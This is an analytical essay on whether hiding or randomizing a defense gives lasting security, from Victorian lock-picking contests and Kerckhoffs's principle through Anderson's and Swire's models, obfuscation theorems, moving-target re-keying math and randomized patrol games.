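# Does Hiding or Randomizing a Defense Give Lasting Security, or Only Delay Attackers Who Adapt?

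## What it means to hide a defense, and how its worth over time is measured

Security through obscurity means protecting something by keeping attackers ignorant of how the protection works. A householder who leaves a spare key under a flowerpot relies on it, because anybody who looks under the pot can open the door. Locksmiths everywhere know how the door's lock works, and the householder needs to keep only the cut of the key from strangers. If the key goes missing, a locksmith can fit a new cylinder.

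Computer systems use both hidden and randomized defenses. Banks keep the rules of their fraud checks private, game companies scramble the code that looks for cheaters, and operating systems shuffle where programs sit in memory. Companies that run AI models must also decide whether to hide or randomize their safety filters, which are the models or rules that check what goes into or comes out of an AI model and block harmful content. Whether such protection lasts depends on the adaptive attacker, someone who studies a particular defense and changes the attack to suit it. Almost any unfamiliar obstacle will stop an attacker who never adapts, so the dispute is over what happens once adaptive attackers have had time to learn.

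### From picked locks to captured ciphers

In the summer of 1851, Alfred Charles Hobbs, who was in London to represent an American lockmaker at the Great Exhibition, opened two locks that the British public believed nobody could pick. One was the Chubb firm's "detector" lock (Churchill, 2015, *The spectacle of security*). The other was a Bramah & Co. padlock that had sat for decades in the firm's shop window beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to open it.

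Bramah's design was public; a German technical encyclopedia had printed a dozen pages on it, with engravings. Its security depended on eighteen sliders, each of which the key had to push to exactly the right depth. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), granted that trying every combination would take a picker thousands of years. Hobbs instead worked out the depth of each slider separately. He kept a turning force on the barrel, which made a wrongly placed slider resist his needle. He then felt for the notch that freed the slider, recorded the depth on a strip of brass and went on to the next. He worked on the lock alone for 51 hours over sixteen days, though he had opened the Chubb lock in 25 minutes, in front of eleven witnesses.

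The contests also started a dispute about publicity. *The Times* worried that an interest in lock-picking would spread to the wrong people. Hobbs and Dodd replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know its methods, so keeping quiet harms only honest owners.

The best-known rule against relying on a secret design comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs. In *La cryptographie militaire*, written for French officers in 1883, he set six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, which so many people had to carry that any battle might expose them. He expected the key to stay secret, and he also required that correspondents be able to remember it without written notes and change it whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing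 La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the rule often forget this requirement.

Kerckhoffs also rejected the view of some authorities that a cipher was good enough if it took the enemy three or four hours to break, since orders in the field mattered for no longer than that. They thought this especially true if the army could change keys at will. Kerckhoffs replied that a besieged commander's message to a relieving army stays sensitive for much longer than a day, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. He considered changing keys essential, but called it "un avantage trompeur" (a deceptive advantage) that nobody should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign.

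Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned the rule into a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He supposed that "the enemy knows the system being used" and lacks only the key. If the enemy is unsure which of several systems he faces, the analyst can treat the choice of system as part of the key. Shannon admitted that the assumption was pessimistic but judged it "in the long run realistic", because the user of any system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually. A secret design may still help until then, but Shannon did not try to estimate how long that would be.

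Shannon calculated how much intercepted text an enemy needs before a fixed key stops giving protection in principle. Let *H(K)* be the logarithm of the number of equally likely keys and *D* the redundancy of the language per letter. After roughly *H(K)/D* letters of intercepted text, only one plausible solution remains. For a simple substitution cipher in English, that is about 30 letters. Past that point, only the work of finding the solution protects the message, and Shannon noted that this work can differ greatly between two ciphers with equally large keys. Perfect secrecy, in which the enemy learns nothing from interception, requires the sender to produce fresh key at least as fast as the message.

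### Five kinds of hiding

People use "obscurity" to mean at least five things. They differ in what an attacker has to learn and in how hard that is for the defender to replace afterwards.

A secret design is a defense that depends on attackers not knowing how it works. To defeat it, they must learn the method itself, such as the signs a fraud check looks for or the wiring of a cipher machine. If one attacker publishes the method, all the others can learn it. Replacing it takes a lot of work, since the defender has to invent, test and distribute a new one.

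Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Software companies use it against man-at-the-end attackers, who own the machine that runs the protected program and can therefore copy, pause, alter and rerun it without limit. Such an attacker only needs to understand enough of the program to find the part that does the checking, then remove or imitate it. A tool can scramble the program again with little effort, but if the underlying checks stay the same, an attacker who has understood them once already knows what to look for in the new version.

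A randomized defense may use a public method, but it depends on a random choice that the attacker does not know, such as where a program's parts are placed in memory. Kerckhoffs's key is an earlier form of the same idea. Attackers must discover the choice, guess it, or find an attack that works regardless of it. The defender can usually make a new random choice with almost no effort.

In a moving-target defense, the defender repeats the random choice over time, for example by regularly changing the addresses of a network's machines. Attackers then have to learn the current choice and use it before the next change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *moving target defense* gives the aims as increasing attackers' uncertainty, shortening their window of opportunity and making probing take more effort. Replacing the choice is part of the design, but it causes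 the defender continuing administrative work and inconvenience.

Hidden feedback is a defense against probes, the inputs an attacker sends to learn about a defense from its responses. The defender withholds what the system detected, or reveals it late, so attackers must work out which of their actions gave them away. For example, a login page may reject an attempt without revealing whether the name or the password was wrong. The defender can easily change the delay or the wording, but cannot take back answers already given. Hobbs succeeded because the locks gave him feedback, letting him test each slider or tumbler separately. Chubb's detector, which caught when a picker lifted a tumbler too high and so alerted the owner, may even have made matters worse. Some fifteen years before Hobbs's success, an encyclopedia writer had suggested that a picker could fix the detector in place and use it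 as a "director" to gauge how far to raise the tumblers, though Hobbs left the detector alone.

### Three answers

Bellovin and Bush (2002) take the harshest view of secrecy in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a short draft the two AT&T researchers wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. They argued that a hidden flaw is less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Intruders share flaws to gain status, so word spreads quickly among them, while professionals who keep quiet deny their colleagues the chance to find a fix. Their example was a weakness in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Attackers knew of it long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush believed the silence probably delayed cryptographic protection for the system. They still favored giving the manufacturer a short early warning before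 publishing a flaw. The draft describes one case and does not count others. It also objects only to hiding flaws that could be fixed, which differs from hiding a random choice or the sensitivity of an alarm.

An article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, defends secrecy as an extra layer. Moving a file server to an unusual port, a numbered entry point on the machine, will defeat automatic attacks that try only the usual ports. If the server has no other protection, anyone with a scanning tool will still find it and get in. When secrecy is added to sound access controls, however, intruders have to work out the system from outside, and each further query raises the chance that an administrator notices. The article says military ciphers follow Shannon's assumption and keep their designs secret as well. The benefit seems to depend heavily on someone reading the logs, since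 otherwise the extra queries add little risk for an intruder. BCS also largely concedes Bellovin and Bush's concern that designers who trust in obscurity may put off repairs.

Advocates of moving-target defense hope it will do more than delay attackers. In a doctoral dissertation, Zhuang (2015) argued that attackers have the advantage of time because they can study a static system at their leisure, whereas a system that keeps changing invalidates what they have learned and forces them to look again. Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *Moving Target Defense: Creating Asymmetric Uncertainty for Cyber Threats*, presented the approach as a way to reverse the attackers' advantage in the defenders' favor. A trade article in GCN (2019) went furthest, predicting that it could potentially "shift the power to the defenders for good". The article compared it to military radios that hop rapidly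 between frequencies and have resisted jamming for decades. These radios still depend on the radio spectrum, as the article acknowledges, and keep the weaknesses that come with it. Kerckhoffs's doubt also applies, because an army that can change its keys may not manage to keep changing them.

### Measures of lasting worth

These disagreements are largely about speed, so evidence on them has to include a measure of time. Time to break is the elapsed time or skilled labor from a defense's release to its first working bypass. These two measures can differ greatly. Hobbs picked the Bramah lock with 51 hours of work over thirty days, with an interruption, about forty years after the lock was made. The hours are a fair guide to how hard the lock was to pick, while the forty years mostly reflect how few people had tried. Churchill records only one challenger before Hobbs.

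Breaking a defense takes labor, money and equipment, and the attacker risks getting caught. The first break can demand far more than later ones. Hobbs opened the Chubb lock in 25 minutes, then locked it again with his instruments in seven. The gap is wider still with software, because whoever finds a bypass can often copy it to thousands of others for nothing.

When defenders close each bypass that attackers find, one useful measure is the share of time that attacks work. If attackers need *B* days to find a bypass and the defender then needs *R* days to close it, attacks work *R/(B + R)* of the time. With ten days to find a bypass and two to close it, the share is one-sixth. If attackers learn enough to find a bypass in two days, the share rises to half, even though the defender works as fast as before.

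Decay is the fall in a defense's effect as attackers learn while the defense stays the same. Renewal is a change to the defense that makes attackers' earlier learning less useful. Not every repair achieves renewal. After 1851 Chubb added teeth and notches to its locks that defeated the weighted lever Hobbs had used to keep pressure on the bolt. Hobbs and Dodd answered that a skilled picker could still find the resistance with momentary pressure and use that to make a false key. They were hardly neutral, since Hobbs himself corrected the proofs of the book. If they were right, Chubb had made one tool useless, but pickers could still use the understanding behind it. One way to detect this is to measure how long attackers take to break the defense after each change. If that time keeps shrinking, they are probably carrying their learning over, though better tools or more attackers could produce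 the same pattern.

A single successful break is weak evidence that a defense was worthless. Bramah & Co. protested that only an experimenter could have the conditions Hobbs had, with sole access to the lock and an instrument fixed in the keyhole. The Great Exhibition's jury also doubted that picking a lock under such conditions proved it insecure. Later evidence partly supported them. Churchill cites George Price, a safe-maker whose many inquiries in the 1850s turned up no thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later, Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings and attributed two to picking. Thieves found other ways in. The gang behind the railway bullion robbery of 1855 copied the keys, and burglars at a Cornhill jeweler's in 1865 hammered wedges into the safe's frame until they could wrench the door open. The locks had largely stopped picking, but Churchill argues that the contests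 also kept makers preoccupied with it while the safes themselves stayed weak.

A defense's survival so far is poor evidence that it is secure. In 1854 Hobbs failed to pick Edwin Cotterill's lock within a 24-hour limit. Eight years later Cotterill declared it rather late to dispute the lock's security, even though Hobbs had by then claimed to have picked one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued formally that seeing a system fail shows it is insecure, but no observation can show it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that nobody will ever guess it.

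Even a formal proof of security can fall short because, as Herley notes, it starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If an assumption about what attackers cannot do is wrong, the mistake comes to light when one of them does it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security to mathematics, where the philosopher Imre Lakatos held that even theorems evolve through proofs and refutations, and argues that security claims must also evolve in response to counterexamples.

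Herley's argument still allows for a claim that evidence can refute, if the claim names a period. Nobody can disprove that a defense will fail one day, but the claim that skilled attackers will break it within ninety days can be disproved if they spend those ninety days trying.

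## Theory: when keeping a design secret helps

Anyone who predicts that a secret design will hold for ninety days needs a theory of how attackers find its flaws. Several researchers have modeled this formally. They reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about who is looking for flaws and what attackers learn from a failed attempt.

### Anderson's symmetry

The best-known result is in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), where the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that making flaws harder to find hinders attackers and defenders equally, so secrecy makes no difference in the long run. He called a system closed if its flaws are hard to find, whatever the reason. A vendor can close a system by withholding its source code, and a law against reporting defects can have much the same effect.

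Anderson started from the observation that a large program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before it can run for 10,000 hours between failures. A bug that shows up in any one test with a small probability *r* survives *t* tests with a probability of about *e^(−rt)*. Suppose a program has many bugs with widely varying values of *r*, and programmers fix each one as soon as a tester hits it. The chance that the next test (an attacker's attempt counts as one) hits a remaining bug then falls roughly as *K/t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

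Suppose the vendor withholds the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker's next attempt then succeeds only 1/λ as often. But if the defenders' testers also worked without the source, their *t* tests removed only as many bugs as *t/λ* tests with it would have. An attacker with the source would now succeed at a rate of *K/(t/λ)*, or *λK/t*. An attacker without it succeeds 1/λ as often as that, which brings the rate back to *K/t*.

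Secrecy does help if the defenders test with the source and attackers have to work without it. Anderson's formula also implies how long the advantage lasts. Suppose the vendor's staff run *s* tests with the source, then outside users run *t* more without it and report what they find. An attacker without the source succeeds at a rate of *K/(λs + t)*, compared with *K/(s + t)* if everybody had it. With λ at 100, the closed system starts 100 times harder to break than the open one. It is about twice as hard to break once outsiders have run 100 times as many tests as the staff, and only 10% harder once they have run 1,000 times as many. Anderson expected outside testing to overtake the staff's quickly, since dozens of employees might test a large product before tens of thousands of people try the trial version.

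Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) spelled out the assumptions behind his theorem. Bugs must be numerous and independent, testers must find them at random, and programmers must fix them at once. He compared the theorem to one in economics, which holds that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Auctions of mobile-phone spectrum raised huge sums in Britain and very little in the Netherlands, and economists use their theorem to work out which condition failed. Anderson wanted people to use his theorem the same way, to work out which assumption fails when open and closed systems are not equally secure.

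One condition that can fail is that fixing bugs steadily improves security. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, so they have roughly one chance in a thousand of having fixed the one that the attacker uses. In such a system, λ no longer cancels, so hiding the design slows the attacker by the full factor, and the repairs that the defenders miss would hardly have mattered. Real products may resemble this system. Anderson cites a 2004 study by Eric Rescorla, who found that discovery was depleting the supply of flaws in real products very slowly, if at all. Anderson considered the data consistent with his model, but they are also compatible with a lasting benefit from secrecy.

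Timing can also break the symmetry. When somebody publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can read the source code of Linux, which is open, to see if the attack applies. To check Windows, whose source is closed, the attacker must first build test tools. Defenders can be slow too. IBM used to fix a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson thought these short-run effects might dominate network security, because most attacks used flaws for which a patch already existed.

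Some field evidence bears on this point, though it concerns publishing flaws rather than designs. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that their finders announced publicly with flaws they first reported privately. The researchers' article for LSE describes the data as 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws started and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Private reporting delayed attacks, which helps only if defenders use the extra time.

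### Ambushes and mass-market software

Anderson's attacker can test forever and loses nothing by failing. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) considers attackers who may get only one try. His example is a pit in a path, covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it will not stop anyone who has seen the cover collapse.

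How long the pit stays useful depends on how many attacks come, how much attackers learn from each one, and whether they share what they learn. The defender can also dig new pits between attacks, which makes the next trespasser's attempt more like a first attack. Swire combined these factors into how close each attack comes to being a first attack. He called this the "uniqueness" of the defense in his 2004 article, according to the Cybersecurity Wiki entry *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

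Secrecy helps a one-off ambush by all of these criteria. Swire's modern example was a power grid or air-defense network in which an attacker has to knock out several control centers, perhaps in a particular order. Small probes don't show how the whole system will respond, and attackers can't rehearse the full attack, so they find the hidden defenses only after they have committed themselves.

Mass-market software gains little from secrecy. Suppose there are twelve ways to hack a program, and the designer booby-traps eleven of them so that the program freezes permanently. A hacker with one copy will probably fail, but a hacker with many copies can try each way in turn, ruin at most eleven copies, and post the answer online. Swire compared this to video games, where players publish the secrets of a new release almost as soon as it appears. The vendor also has trouble keeping a flaw secret while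 fixing it, because millions of customers need the patch and some of them are hackers.

Dave Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a post to a security mailing list, thought the frozen copies were irrelevant because an attacker can run any program as many times as needed and never needs more than one copy. Swire replied that this does not hold for software running on somebody else's machine, where the attacker's access may be intermittent. Both seem right about their own cases. A man-at-the-end attacker, who controls the machine running the software, can test almost any trap repeatedly, but the operator of a remote service can at least limit the number of tries.

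Surveillance is a special case because a hidden camera can film intruders without their learning that it exists. The camera can stay secret through many attacks if the defender is careful about acting on the pictures. Swire's example is the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States during the First World War. British codebreakers wanted Washington to see it, so they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, and they went on reading German messages.

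Swire's interviews with security staff suggested that attackers often share what they know slowly. Many intruders were following a script that someone else had written, and they did not know what to do if a step failed. A secret that a skilled attacker would work out may still stop these intruders until someone writes a better script.

The other half of Swire's 2004 model covers how much disclosure helps the defenders. Publishing a military base's traps helps the enemy but not the garrison, because commanders can tell their own soldiers about the traps privately. A software maker can't privately reach all the strangers who use its product and could improve it, so Swire expected openness to do more good for software.

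### Attackers with limited ingenuity

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) pointed out that modern cryptographers go further by assuming that an attacker with limited computing power will still find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic called this attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and asked what changes if attackers and defenders both have limited ability to work out each other's methods.

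In game theory, a poker player who cannot see the other hands has imperfect information. A player who also does not know how cautious or reckless the opponents are has incomplete information. Pavlovic compared a secret key to the cards and a secret design to the opponents' habits. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, defenders should rely only on keeping the key secret. Pavlovic thought real security is a game of incomplete information, in which each side can improve its odds by studying the other and hiding information about itself.

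Pavlovic illustrated this with a toy war between two territories that have equal forces. A defender who holds a compact round fortress must guard the whole border, while the surrounding attacker can see where the defense is thin. If the defender gives up a little ground as bait, he can watch how the attacker moves there and prepare for what comes next. The defender wins in the long run, but this depends on having ground to spare and on the attacker taking every bait, which Pavlovic admitted is too simple.

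Pavlovic's more original suggestion was to measure how hard an attack is to invent, separately from how hard it is to run. He proposed taking the shortest program that turns a description of the system into a working attack, and counting how long that program runs. As an extreme case, he imagined a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. The attack might run in seconds, but finding it would have required a proof that, as of 2011, mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

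Attackers can copy one another's bypasses, though, so this kind of obscurity determines how long the first break takes but gives little protection afterwards. Pavlovic also offered no way to show that attacks on an actual product are hard to invent. He assumed that each side can read the other's programs, so he did not expect hiding the code to make attacks harder to invent.

### What cryptographers proved about obfuscation

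DVDs show why he was pessimistic about hidden code. The film on a disc is encrypted, but the disc has to carry the key or nobody could play it. The protection therefore depends on users not knowing where to look, and reverse engineers found out. Pavlovic notes that the cipher was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds by trying possibilities.

An ideal obfuscator would hide such a key by ensuring that someone holding the program's code could learn only what they could learn by feeding in inputs and reading the outputs. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no tool can do this for every program.

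The proof uses a program designed to reveal its secrets when given its own code. In simplified form, the program contains a long random password and a long random reply. If a user enters the password, it returns the reply. If a user enters the code of another program, it runs that code on the password and prints all its secrets if the result is the reply. It returns zero for any other input. Someone who can only run the program will see only zeros, because they cannot guess the password or write a program that produces the reply. Someone who has the code can enter a copy of it. However thoroughly a tool has scrambled that code, the copy still returns the reply when given the password, so the program prints its secrets.

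The theorem rules out a universal obfuscation tool. Pavlovic also read it as confirming practical experience that reverse engineering usually works, but it doesn't prove that. Barak and colleagues built a peculiar program to defeat such a tool, and some useful programs can still hide a secret well. For example, a login system can store a one-way scramble of a strong password and check what users type against it without containing the password itself. The theorem also doesn't indicate how long an ordinary obfuscated program will resist an expert.

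The same 2001 paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. A tool meets this goal if, given two programs of equal size that always produce the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of the two it scrambled. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such a tool on assumptions that cryptographers already considered sound. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested in 1976 that a public encryption key could be made by obfuscating a program with a secret key inside. Sahai and Brent Waters showed that even this weaker goal is enough to make a version of their idea work.

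Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that the differences between programs that behave identically stay hidden. If a game's cheat detector looks for a particular file, every equivalent program looks for that file too, and a player can discover this by experiment. The guarantee also does not stop a user from copying the whole program or recording a film as it plays. The known methods slow programs down enormously. Commercial tools instead use faster transformations with no comparable proof, so buyers have to judge them by how long skilled people take to undo them.

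### When delay is enough

A defense that is certain to fail can still protect a system if it holds for longer than it takes to detect the attack and respond. *Time Based Security* (1999), by the security writer Winn Schwartau, writes this condition as *P > D + R*, where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is the detection time and *R* is the response time.

Suppose an intruder needs five hours to get through a company's controls. The staff notice after four hours and take two more to shut the intruder out, so the intruder has an hour inside. If keeping the network's layout secret adds three hours of searching, the intruder needs eight hours to get in, and the staff stop the attack after six. The extra three hours would not help if the staff took a week to notice, and would not be needed if they could react within an hour.

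If the first intruder escapes with a map of the network, the next one may need only two hours and finish four hours before the company can respond. The company then has to change the layout or respond much faster. One way to change the layout is to do so at random, an approach that has its own theory.

Schwartau's condition also assumes that the defender can start detecting an attack as soon as it begins. A man-at-the-end attacker can spend months working on a copy at home without setting off an alarm, then use the finished bypass in seconds. Against such attackers, hours of protection measured in the laboratory may add nothing to *P* in the field. Delay helps most when attackers have to learn how the defense works where the defender can see them. This is one reason to hide the alarms. Bruce Schneier argued in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) that hidden sensors with a rapid response would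 protect networks far better than firewalls.

Delay can also be enough when the thing being protected soon loses its value. An exam paper needs to stay secret only until the exam starts, and a publisher may gain sales if pirates need a few weeks to copy a new game. But Kerckhoffs's objection to short-lived ciphers still applies when a method is reused. If a football broadcast is worthless the next day, a scrambling method that takes two days to break is good enough for that match. If breaking it reveals how the method works, however, next week's match may have no protection.

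### The reviewers whom secrecy keeps out

Banks protect the PINs typed into cash machines with special cryptographic processors. Anderson wrote in 2005 that these had been around for some twenty years and that few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more soon followed, making the technology largely ineffective. As with the Bramah lock, the long period without published attacks mostly meant that few outsiders had tried to find flaws. Secrecy had delayed both the attacks and the repairs, so the banks then faced many flaws at once.

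In Anderson's experience, vendors of security products often kept quiet about bugs until something like television coverage forced them to act. His team agreed to give one vendor a grace period before publishing, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Attempts to enforce silence can also backfire. When Citibank sought an injunction in 2003 to prevent disclosure of flaws in cash-machine systems, Anderson and his colleagues published their attacks just before the hearing, and the report was downloaded more than 110,000 times.

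These cases could be unrepresentative, but Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give a general reason to expect problems from secrecy. In their simplest model, two hackers choose where to look for flaws. There are two systems, which are identical except that examining the closed one costs *k*. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit them for a larger reward. Both would rather avoid competition, so a hacker may pay *k* to have the closed system to himself. Bad hackers are more willing to pay because they have more to gain. Someone who finds a flaw in the closed system is therefore more likely to be bad than someone who finds one in the open system.

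The proof requires the bad hacker's reward to be at least twice *k*. If examining the system costs more than this allows, it may attract nobody, and secrecy works. Even at lower costs, a closed system is less likely to have any finder, so its overall risk is higher only if enough hackers are looking. Park and Park think this condition is realistic. When hackers choose independently and five are expected to examine a system, the chance that none does is below 1%.

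Park and Park define closed systems broadly, including companies that threaten to sue researchers or pay nothing for reports as well as those that hide how a product works. A company that keeps its design secret but invites experts in and pays them well could avoid much of the problem. Park and Park also leave out how quickly the owner repairs a reported flaw, though they note that AI tools now let many more people find flaws while human developers are falling behind with the fixes. If good hackers see less point in reporting flaws that nobody repairs, the argument against secrecy gets stronger. But easier searching could shrink *k* and with it the difference between the two systems.

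### What remains to be measured

The models can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and sometimes when it reverses, but a defender cannot use them to determine which conclusion applies to a particular product. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called Swire's model semi-mathematical because the model ranks its factors as high or low and gives no numbers. Swire agreed in a comment on the blog that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack.

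Anderson's λ is also hard to measure. He cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. But the important question is whether secrecy slows attackers more than it slows the people who would repair the system, and using a single λ for both assumes that it doesn't. He suggested studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version. Estimating delay requires two missing figures, the time it takes to break a defense under realistic conditions and how much less time the second attacker needs. Experimenters can measure both by timing people as they try to break a protected program.

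## Theory: randomized and moving defenses

A random choice is far easier to replace than a secret design. The security gained by replacing it depends on what attackers need to know, how they learn it and how many attempts they get.

### What a new key does to five kinds of attack

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) models randomized defenses for a server with a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender uses a random key to transform the program in a way that preserves its normal behavior but breaks attacks written for the original. One such transformation, address space randomization, puts the program's parts in random places in memory, so an attack that jumps to a fixed address lands in the wrong place and usually crashes the program. Another, instruction set randomization, stores the program's instructions in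 scrambled form and unscrambles them just before they run. The same unscrambling turns any code an attacker inserts into nonsense.

An attacker who learns the key can adapt the attack to it, but the new attack works only until the defender changes the key. Evans and colleagues thought changing the key often helped much less than people expected, and they examined five kinds of attack to show why.

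Circumvention attacks do not depend on the key, so changing it does not stop them. Return-oriented programming, for example, strings together fragments of code that the program already contains. Because the attacker injects no instructions, scrambling the instruction set does not block the attack. Some defenses also leave parts of a program unrandomized. Apple's Snow Leopard system randomized the position of shared libraries but not of the program's own code and data. And an attack that inserts commands into a website's database queries works wherever the program sits in memory.

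In a deputy attack, the attacker gets the program to apply the key for them. The running program often has to contain both the key and the code that uses it, so the attack can work without the attacker learning the key. Changing the key doesn't stop the attack, because the program will apply the new key too.

Brute-force attacks try keys until one works. A 16-bit key has 65,536 possible values, few enough that researchers guessed such keys on a real web server in under four minutes on average. If the key stays the same, each failed guess rules out one value, and the attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If the defender changes the key after every guess, failures rule out nothing and the average rises to 65,536. Against pure guessing, re-keying can never do better than this doubling, however long the key, and adding one bit to the key would have the same effect.

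Attackers can also cover more addresses with each guess. If they put 127 do-nothing instructions in front of their code, a jump to any of those instructions still leads to the code, so one guess can cover up to 128 addresses. In the best case for the attacker, this cuts the 65,536 possibilities to 512.

Probing attacks make the server leak part of the key, for instance by returning memory that includes an address. Re-keying helps if it happens between the leak and the attack. But attackers' software can build the attack from the leaked address automatically, so the defender has only about two network round trips in which to re-key. Evans and colleagues thought that re-keying so often would be too great a burden for most services.

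### Learning a key one byte at a time

Re-keying looked most promising against incremental attacks, in which the attacker needs many successful probes of the same key. The example that Evans and colleagues used was a proposed processor that scrambles instructions with a four-byte key. Such a key has about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who can test each byte separately, however, faces only four searches among 256 values, much like Hobbs with the sliders of the Bramah lock. One way to run such a test is to inject a tiny instruction that sends the server into an endless loop if the guess is right. A wrong guess usually crashes it, and the attacker can tell the difference from outside. (That particular instruction takes up two bytes, so the real attack usually had to guess in pairs.)

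If the key never changes, an attacker needs 128.5 probes on average to guess each byte. Guessing the whole key takes about 514 probes, and at most 1,024.

If the defender changes the key every *m* probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within one round of *m* probes or start again. There are 256⁴ equally likely keys. Each key that the attacker can find within a round corresponds to one choice of which four of the *m* probes succeed, so there are C(*m*,4) such keys for *m* below 260. The chance of success in each round is therefore C(*m*,4)/256⁴. When *m* is 100, this is 3,921,225/4,294,967,296, or about 0.0009.

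| Probes between key changes | Chance of success per round | Average probes needed | Average time at 100 probes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key never changes | – | 514 | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 110,000 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 930,000 | 2.6 hours |
| 25 | 0.000003 | 8.5 million | 1 day |
| 4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 17 billion | 5.4 years |

Evans and colleagues dismissed re-keying every 50 or 100 probes as ineffective because, they said, the attacker's chance of success quickly passes 90%. By the count above, reaching 90% takes about 250,000 probes if the defender re-keys every 100 probes, and 2.1 million if the defender re-keys every 50. That is quick only for an attacker who can send probes fast without being noticed.

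The defender usually cannot count an attacker's probes, because they look like any other messages, and so has to change the key at fixed intervals. In earlier work that Evans and colleagues cite, changing the key every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. At that interval, an attacker who sends 100 probes a second gets ten probes per key, and the attack takes 24 days on average. An attacker who sends 1,000 a second gets a hundred probes per key and needs less than two minutes. The same defense can be strong or nearly worthless depending on how fast the attacker can probe, so limiting the rate of requests may matter as much as changing the key.

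The defender could also re-key whenever the server crashes, since wrong guesses tend to crash it. The attacker would then need four correct guesses in a row, a one in 4.3 billion chance. But a skilled attacker might find a probe that does not crash the server. Evans and colleagues favored combining timed changes with changes triggered by events.

Combining two randomized defenses can help more than changing one of them faster. If an attacker must guess a 24-bit memory address and an 8-bit piece of an instruction key together, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. If the attacker can test the two separately, there are only about 16.8 million, because the possibilities add instead of multiplying. The combination is no better than address randomization alone against return-oriented programming, which injects no instructions and so isn't affected by the instruction key.

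### Guards, patrols and known odds

In all these cases, the key protects the server only until the attacker learns it. Other random choices still work even when the attacker knows exactly how the defender makes them.

Suppose a guard can watch either a gallery or a shop each night. A thief gains 3 from the gallery if it is unguarded, 1 from the shop if it is unguarded, and nothing from a guarded place. The guard's best fixed choice is to always watch the gallery, in which case the thief robs the shop and gains 1. If the guard instead watches the gallery with probability *p*, the thief can expect 3(1 − *p*) from the gallery and *p* from the shop. The two are equal when *p* is three quarters, and the thief then expects 0.75 wherever he goes. Even if he has learned the odds exactly by watching the guard for a year, he can't expect more than this as long as he cannot tell where the guard is tonight.

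The guard has to choose the right odds. If the guard tosses a fair coin, the thief can expect 1.5 by always going to the gallery, which is worse for the guard than not randomizing. The guard also has to keep each night's choice hidden. If an accomplice tells the thief where the guard is, the thief gains 1 on three nights out of four and 3 on the other, which again averages 1.5. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general result for a defender who randomly chooses which network links to monitor. If attackers see each draw before they act, randomizing can do no better than the best fixed choice.

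Researchers call this kind of problem a security game. The defender commits to probabilities for each choice, and the attacker studies them and picks the best response. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains that the attacker knows these probabilities but not which choice the defender will make. This is the patrol version of Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system.

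Security agencies have used these models for years. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), Los Angeles International Airport has used a system called ARMOR since 2007 to randomize its road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using a similar scheduler in 2009, and the Coast Guard has one for its harbor patrols. These deployments don't show that the patrols stop attacks. According to the same paper, the evaluation of such systems may be quite limited, and measuring them in the field was a major open problem before TRUSTS, a fare-inspection project that ran the largest field test of security games up to then.

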